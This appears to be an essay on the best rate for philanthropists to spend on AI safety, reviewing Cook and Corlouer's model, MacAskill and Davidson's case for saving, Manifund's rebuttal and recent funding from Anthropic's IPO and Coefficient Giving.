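Capacity grows at a rate r that starts at 40% a year and falls towards 20%. The exponent η is 0.3, as for research in the main model, and c(t) again falls as competition increases, but never below 0.5. λ_C is −0.5, so direct work loses about 39% of its value in a year. The chance of success, Q, depends on direct work plus the fraction f of remaining capacity that the community can use after a fire alarm. The constants κ and σ set the steepness of the success curve and the point where it reaches 50%. The aim is still to maximise U.

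If the median forecast for AGI is 2030, the community should use up 5% to 10% of its capacity a year. If the median is 2040 or 2050, it should use up at most about 3% a year in the near term and put the rest into growth.

This doesn't show that funders should spend money faster. If a foundation spends a fifth of its money on training new safety researchers, that is very fast spending in the main model, but in the alternate model it is mostly building capacity and hardly counts as crunching. The post also doesn't estimate how much capacity the community was already using up, so there is nothing to compare the 3% or the 10% with. The results do suggest that people with short timelines should do more work with immediate benefits. For people with longer timelines, the main lesson is to keep building capacity, and how much money that takes is a separate question.

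In every case, the greatest effort comes after the year in which AGI is most likely to arrive. One reader of the post found this counterintuitive enough to wonder whether it was a reason to reject the model. Cook and Corlouer explain that waiting makes sense as long as capacity grows faster than the discounted probability of AGI falls. The probability falls slowly just after its peak, while capacity grows by at least 20% a year, so waiting another year gains more than it loses.

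The result is less strange than it sounds because the timelines are log-normal curves, which have a long tail and peak well before their median. In the 2030 timelines used for this model, which give a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 and 75% by 2040, the most likely single year for AGI is 2024. For the 2040 and 2050 medians, the most likely years are about 2027 and 2033. An effort that peaks after those dates could still peak before the median year, when the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50%.

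The low early rates depend on the curve starting from zero. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that someone who thinks AGI has a real chance of arriving within the next few years should spend at a higher rate at the start.

### How much do accurate timelines matter?

Because timelines change the best spending rate so much, Cook tested in December 2022 whether more accurate forecasts would be very valuable. He imagined a funder divided between a short forecast, with a median of 2027, and a longer one based on Metaculus, with a median of 2039. The funder then changes how likely it thinks each forecast is to be right. Cook compared the best spending schedule for the new view with the best one for the old view, judging both by the new view.

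If a funder goes from being almost certain of the longer forecast to almost certain of the shorter one, changing their spending schedule to match raises U by 35% to 40%. If their belief shifts the other way, changing the schedule raises U by about 20%. In the alternate model, the gains are 45% and 18%. These figures are for medium difficulty. On a hard problem, funders who were confident in short timelines and turn out to be wrong gain the most, presumably because their old plan would leave them with too little money for later.

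Smaller changes in the funder's probability for the short forecast hardly matter. Changing the schedule brings little or no gain if that probability moves by less than ten percentage points, and even a move from 40% to 60% makes very little difference. We would expect this near the best schedule, where the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. So funders don't need a precise forecast, but they should worry about being very confident in a wrong one.

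Cook argued that funders should spend more whatever their timelines, because they were spending well below the best rate even for the longer forecast. The Monte Carlo results weaken this argument because their best rate is much closer to what funders were already spending. Cook expected the gains from better timelines to be smaller in the Monte Carlo version, and was less confident in them than in his earlier spending results.

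### Could extra spending be useless or harmful?

Some readers doubted the recommendation for reasons mostly unrelated to timing. One thought it would clearly be a terrible idea for funders to lower their standards until they were spending the recommended share, and asked which part of the model was wrong. The reader suggested that funders might already be supporting every project that would do more good than harm. Fast spending might also backfire by giving effective altruism a reputation for extravagance.

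The model assumes that projects get worse as spending rises but never run out or do harm. Quadrupling the research budget always buys 52% more research that year, whether the original budget is $10m or $10bn. If good projects had in fact run out at the 2022 level of spending, a higher rate would have achieved nothing until someone started new ones.

Cook and Corlouer partly accept this. They write that funders seemed short of both people to vet grants and good projects that could absorb more money. But they expected returns to diminish less steeply in future, since grantmakers can fund new projects and build their own capacity. They also suggest a version of the model in which money achieves more if funders increase their spending gradually. That would favour raising the rate over several years instead of jumping straight to 12% or 30%, though the later increases would be useful only if some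 of the early money went into vetting and new organisations.

Cook and Corlouer also acknowledge that heavy spending could do harm by drawing attention to AI and speeding up investment in making it more capable. In the model, spending more doesn't make AGI arrive sooner. They thought the links between safety spending and AI progress would have little effect on the results overall, because more capable AI might also help with safety research, but they didn't test this.

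## Does the case for spending faster hold in 2026?

The FTX cryptocurrency exchange filed for bankruptcy eighteen days after Cook and Corlouer published their post. They had estimated the effective altruism movement's wealth at $32.3bn, including the $17bn fortune of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried.

Losing that money lowers the spending rate the model recommends, because a poorer funder should spend a smaller share of its capital. It also undermines the reason for setting the growth rate, r, at 20%. Cook chose that figure because the movement's wealth had grown from $10bn in 2015 to $32.3bn, but without Bankman-Fried's money it had grown to only $15.3bn, or about 6% a year. Cook and Corlouer tested a similar rate, 5%, as a "highly pessimistic" case. The best spending rate in that case was lower, but still above what funders were spending.

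In Cook and Corlouer's nine cases, moving the median date for AGI from 2040 to 2030 raised the best spending rate at every level of difficulty. Some forecasts are now shorter still. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35% to 65% chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. But even Cook and Corlouer's earliest median was eight years away at the time. They didn't test a median only one or two years away, where some of their simplifications matter much more. Their curve for AGI's arrival starts at zero, so it gives too little weight to the coming months. Their equations also turn money into research at once, whereas a grant to a new organisation may produce little for a year.

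The third change is that the founders and employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, now hold large fortunes. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112bn at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company plans to put a further 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold another $232bn (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*).

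Little of this money is available yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the pledges aren't limited to AI safety. Pollard cites a rough estimate that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37bn a year in intended giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave at $40bn a year and wrote that it depended on two stock-market listings. Donors may also give less than they intend. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

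The new money, if it comes, favours faster spending even before it arrives. Returns diminish within each year, so funders who expect rich years ahead should spend more of what they already hold. Cook and Corlouer doubted that an inflow from new donors would change their recommendations much. But the founders' pledge is 28 times the $4bn that the funder in their model started with, so even a small share of it going to AI would be a large inflow. The new fortunes and shorter timelines probably outweigh the loss of FTX, though finding the spending rate they imply would require rerunning the notebook.

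### The new argument for saving

In 2019, MacAskill gave little weight to interest, but he now expects much larger returns, much sooner. He and Tom Davidson, his colleague at the research group Forethought, discussed the idea in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, an informal Forethought podcast conversation about early-stage research. They think a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, since markets don't seem to have priced it in. They think the philanthropist should then spend most of the money during the intelligence explosion, when AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply.

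In the model, this is mainly a claim about r, the growth rate. A tenfold return means growth of 58% a year if it takes five years and 115% a year if it takes three, both above Cook's range, which stopped at 40%. But high returns alone don't settle how fast to spend. In the simplified formula for the spending rate, an extra percentage point of growth offsets only 0.3 of a point in the yearly chance of AGI, and in the full model, faster growth raised the best spending rate. Growth and the chance of AGI are also linked, since AI investments are most likely to grow tenfold by 2030 if AGI is about to arrive.

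MacAskill and Davidson's second claim is that AI could remove the limit that hiring places on charities. Today, a charity that receives ten times as much money has to find people to hire. If AI could truly replace human workers, a donor could instead direct AI systems to research biodefence, information security, the inner workings of AI, and neglected armchair subjects such as population ethics. They also expect prices to shift when thinking becomes cheap, leaving "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions.

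Cook and Corlouer kept the returns to spending constant over time and expected the links between AI progress and safety research to matter little on balance. That was easier to believe in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

A small change to the simplified formula shows how much it could matter. Suppose AI raises the amount of research that a given budget buys by a proportion g each year. The best spending rate becomes:

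`x_R / M = (h + d − η_R·r − g) / (1 − η_R)`

With Cook's exponent of 0.3, each percentage point of g lowers the rate by 1.4 points, while each point of r lowers it by 0.4. So cheap AI labour is a much better reason to wait than high investment returns. But the formula counts only research done before AGI arrives, so waiting for cheap labour helps only if it becomes available before then.

This is why their third claim, that AGI is not a hard deadline for spending, matters so much. In Cook and Corlouer's model, AGI is a hard deadline, and money left over afterwards is worth nothing. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. If it means the first system that can do most human jobs, donors may still have months or years to spend usefully before anything decisive happens. The model can represent that period as a long fire alarm with high returns on spending, which Cook and Corlouer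 suggested for anyone who expects AI to advance slowly through this stage. But their main results assume no spending after an alarm, so they are a poor guide for someone who agrees with MacAskill that AGI is not a hard deadline.

MacAskill and Davidson raise several doubts about their own case. New money might crowd out what the saver planned to fund, overspending might attract grifters, and a richer world might offer worse opportunities. A donor's values might also drift during a long wait, but they could guard against this by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. MacAskill also worries that the whole argument fails if philanthropists can learn to spend large sums well only through a series of real-world attempts that no amount of AI labour could speed up. This worry is close to Ord's point about serial depth.

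They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, probably because the best project available today could use all of a $10,000 donation but not all of a $10bn one.

### Manifund's reply

The charitable funding platform Manifund replied in August 2026 with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to Manifund, MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be more like 30–50%.

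Spread evenly over the period, 5% comes to about 1.5% of today's budget a year, half the rate that Cook and Corlouer considered too slow. Manifund's range comes to 9% to 15% a year, which is within Cook and Corlouer's range. Cook and Corlouer measured spending against the capital held at the time, so both figures would be lower on their measure if the money grew. Manifund has an interest in the answer because its regranting programme is one of the places where it suggests a donor could put $100m.

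Its main argument is that saving doesn't make a donor richer relative to other donors. Those who expect an intelligence explosion mostly hold AI shares already, so the pledged money will grow as fast as anyone's savings. In Manifund's example, a donor could give $1bn this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the $1bn has grown to $10bn, the $100bn a year that others are waiting to give will also have grown tenfold, and the donor will supply only about 1%.

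Manifund assumes that impact is proportional to a donor's share of the funding, which makes waiting about 50 times worse. With Cook's research exponent, the difference is smaller, and how much worse waiting is depends on how much of the other money goes to the same work. As an illustration based only on the research equation, the table compares giving $1bn now, alongside $1bn from others, with giving $10bn in some later year.

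| Others' spending on the same work in the later year | Research the saved money adds, compared with giving now | How much more productive AI must make research spending to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000bn | 0.1 times | 10 times |
| $400bn | 0.2 times | 5 times |
| $40bn | 0.9 times | 1.1 times |
| $10bn | 2 times | Saving is already ahead |

The first row is Manifund's example. The second assumes that the estimated $40bn a year grows tenfold, and the third assumes that a tenth of that goes to AI safety. In the third row, giving now and saving are nearly equal, and a modest gain from AI labour would make saving better. So Manifund's argument is strong if the new donors concentrate on AI safety, but fairly weak if they mostly fund global health.

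The argument about calendar time depends less on such guesses. New organisations need time to work out what to do, build trust among their staff and earn legitimacy with outsiders, and donors need time to see which grants worked. MacAskill partly agrees. Manifund quotes him as saying that the best use of money will often be to spend it now on things that allow donors to give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Manifund replies that ordinary grants to good organisations already do this. If so, much of the gap between 5% and 30–50% depends on how many existing projects MacAskill would count as preparation.

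They also differ on how much donors can usefully spend now. MacAskill estimated that current opportunities could absorb perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund replied that the 2026 American elections would absorb $20bn, and that having wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. This shows that donors have somewhere to spend the money, but gives little indication of how much good an extra $1bn would do there.

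Manifund also objects that in a world where a donor waits to hand a foundation over to "some aligned AI", humans have already lost their influence. Cook and Corlouer's results partly support this objection, because influence becomes so expensive in their model that a funder should sometimes buy it early even with long timelines. But AI labour could make research cheaper, so a donor could reasonably save a research budget while spending quickly on policy and relationships with AI developers.

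Some of the dispute is about what donors are trying to achieve. A reader of Manifund's reply quoted the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers saving a serious mistake. He argues that by the time the saved money is available, either people will be dead or will have lost control, or things will be going well and funding will be abundant. Carol N (2026), who posted the reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so steering towards the best of them matters more than preventing extinction. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), he and his colleague Mia Taylor discuss how donors might spend money even after superintelligence. Cook and Corlouer's Q counts every future in which AGI goes well as equally good, so it can't capture the differences in value that MacAskill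 emphasises.

### One funder or many?

Both percentages are advice to a large donor, but the right percentage depends on what other donors do. Trammell had raised this problem in his comments on the 2022 post. He wrote that someone who controls the whole AI safety budget faces an optimisation problem, while someone who controls only part of it is in a game, because they have to consider what the others are doing and how they will respond. Games quickly become intractable as modellers add detail. Trammell had used a simple game, and said this partly explained why he had reached different conclusions. He wasn't sure which approach suited AI safety better.

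Cook called this a fair point. The project had begun by looking at funding to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, a field with roughly one large funder. He thought assuming a single funder was still a good enough approximation for AI risk in general, because the funders shared a goal and most of their work probably didn't change how AI companies behaved.

That reply fits 2026 much less well. The new donors include seven founders and potentially thousands of employees, who don't obviously share a goal. Global health and animal welfare charities hope for their money, and the American treasury secretary has said that at least one founder will give to a government savings programme for children. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), said in July that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", as Pollard reported. Donors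 and developers also overlap. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic and a non-voting member of its board, according to a New York Times article quoted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

In Trammell's model, patient donors wait while impatient ones fund the early years. A donor who shares MacAskill's views might therefore be right to give only 5% by 2029 if others are spending quickly. If every large donor did the same, the organisations they hoped to fund later might not exist.

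Of the model's omissions, outside research worried Cook and Corlouer most. They suggested adding a term, y_R(t), to the research equation for outsiders' work, or building a different model in which the funder only speeds up research that would happen anyway. Outside research wouldn't always make the funder's money less useful, because it could lift preparedness onto the steep part of the success curve.

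### What the largest funder is doing

Coefficient Giving has chosen to spend faster. In 2021, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it spent $80m on AI risk. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and expects to commit more than $1bn in 2026. In August 2026 alone, the funder committed $352m.

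Coefficient Giving's two main reasons for spending faster are that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years and that a wave of new philanthropic money may be on its way. MacAskill and Davidson list new money as a reason to question saving, while Coefficient Giving treats it as a reason to build organisations that can use it, arguing that "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years". It also says that most of its work is worth doing even if timelines are long.

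Grants are now larger and are approved faster. Coefficient Giving approved $160m for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, its largest AI safety grant so far. It also approved $10m for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. With Cook's exponent, a sixfold increase in the yearly budget since 2024 would produce only 1.7 times as much research. Coefficient Giving says it is still finding many opportunities it is excited about, which suggests that returns diminish less steeply than Cook guessed, although it is not a neutral judge of its own grants.

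The main limit on spending faster is staff time. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. If they had to direct $1bn a year, each would be responsible for roughly $17m to $33m. Cook and Corlouer noticed the same shortage in 2022 but didn't include it in their equations.

The current spending rate can't be calculated because Coefficient Giving hasn't said how much capital it sets aside for AI. Spending of $1bn a year would be 5% of a $20bn pool and 2% of a $50bn one. In 2025, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit. The New York Times expected the stake to be worth billions, so the capital may have grown as fast as the grants.

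### Should donors sell their AI shares?

A donor who accepts Manifund's argument should sell AI shares as soon as possible and give the proceeds away, before other shareholders do the same. Mowshowitz adds that investing in AI to give more later may speed up what the donor is worried about. This concern is stronger for buying new shares from an AI company than for keeping existing ones, since selling existing shares to another investor takes no money away from the company.

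Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of shares, which is a strong reason to give but not necessarily to spend. As Pollard describes, the company works with providers of donor-advised funds, accounts in which people set money aside for charity and choose the recipients later. Money can stay invested in these accounts for years, and in the model it helps nobody until someone spends it.

Holding on to assets is also risky because so many donors are invested in AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported getting an answer of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher, but these are rough guesses. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI, as are the OpenAI Foundation and the employees of AI companies.

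If a crash cut all AI safety spending by 80%, an additional dollar would buy about three times as much research under Cook's exponent. Money from a donor who had moved into other assets would then be unusually valuable. Another of Chen's commenters replied that funding might be worth much less after such a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly and the danger would be further off. Both effects could be real, and nobody has estimated which is larger.

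However, the risk of a crash is mostly a reason to diversify, since a donor who can sell shares can put the money into other investments without giving it away sooner. Some Anthropic employees can't sell or give away their shares before the spring.
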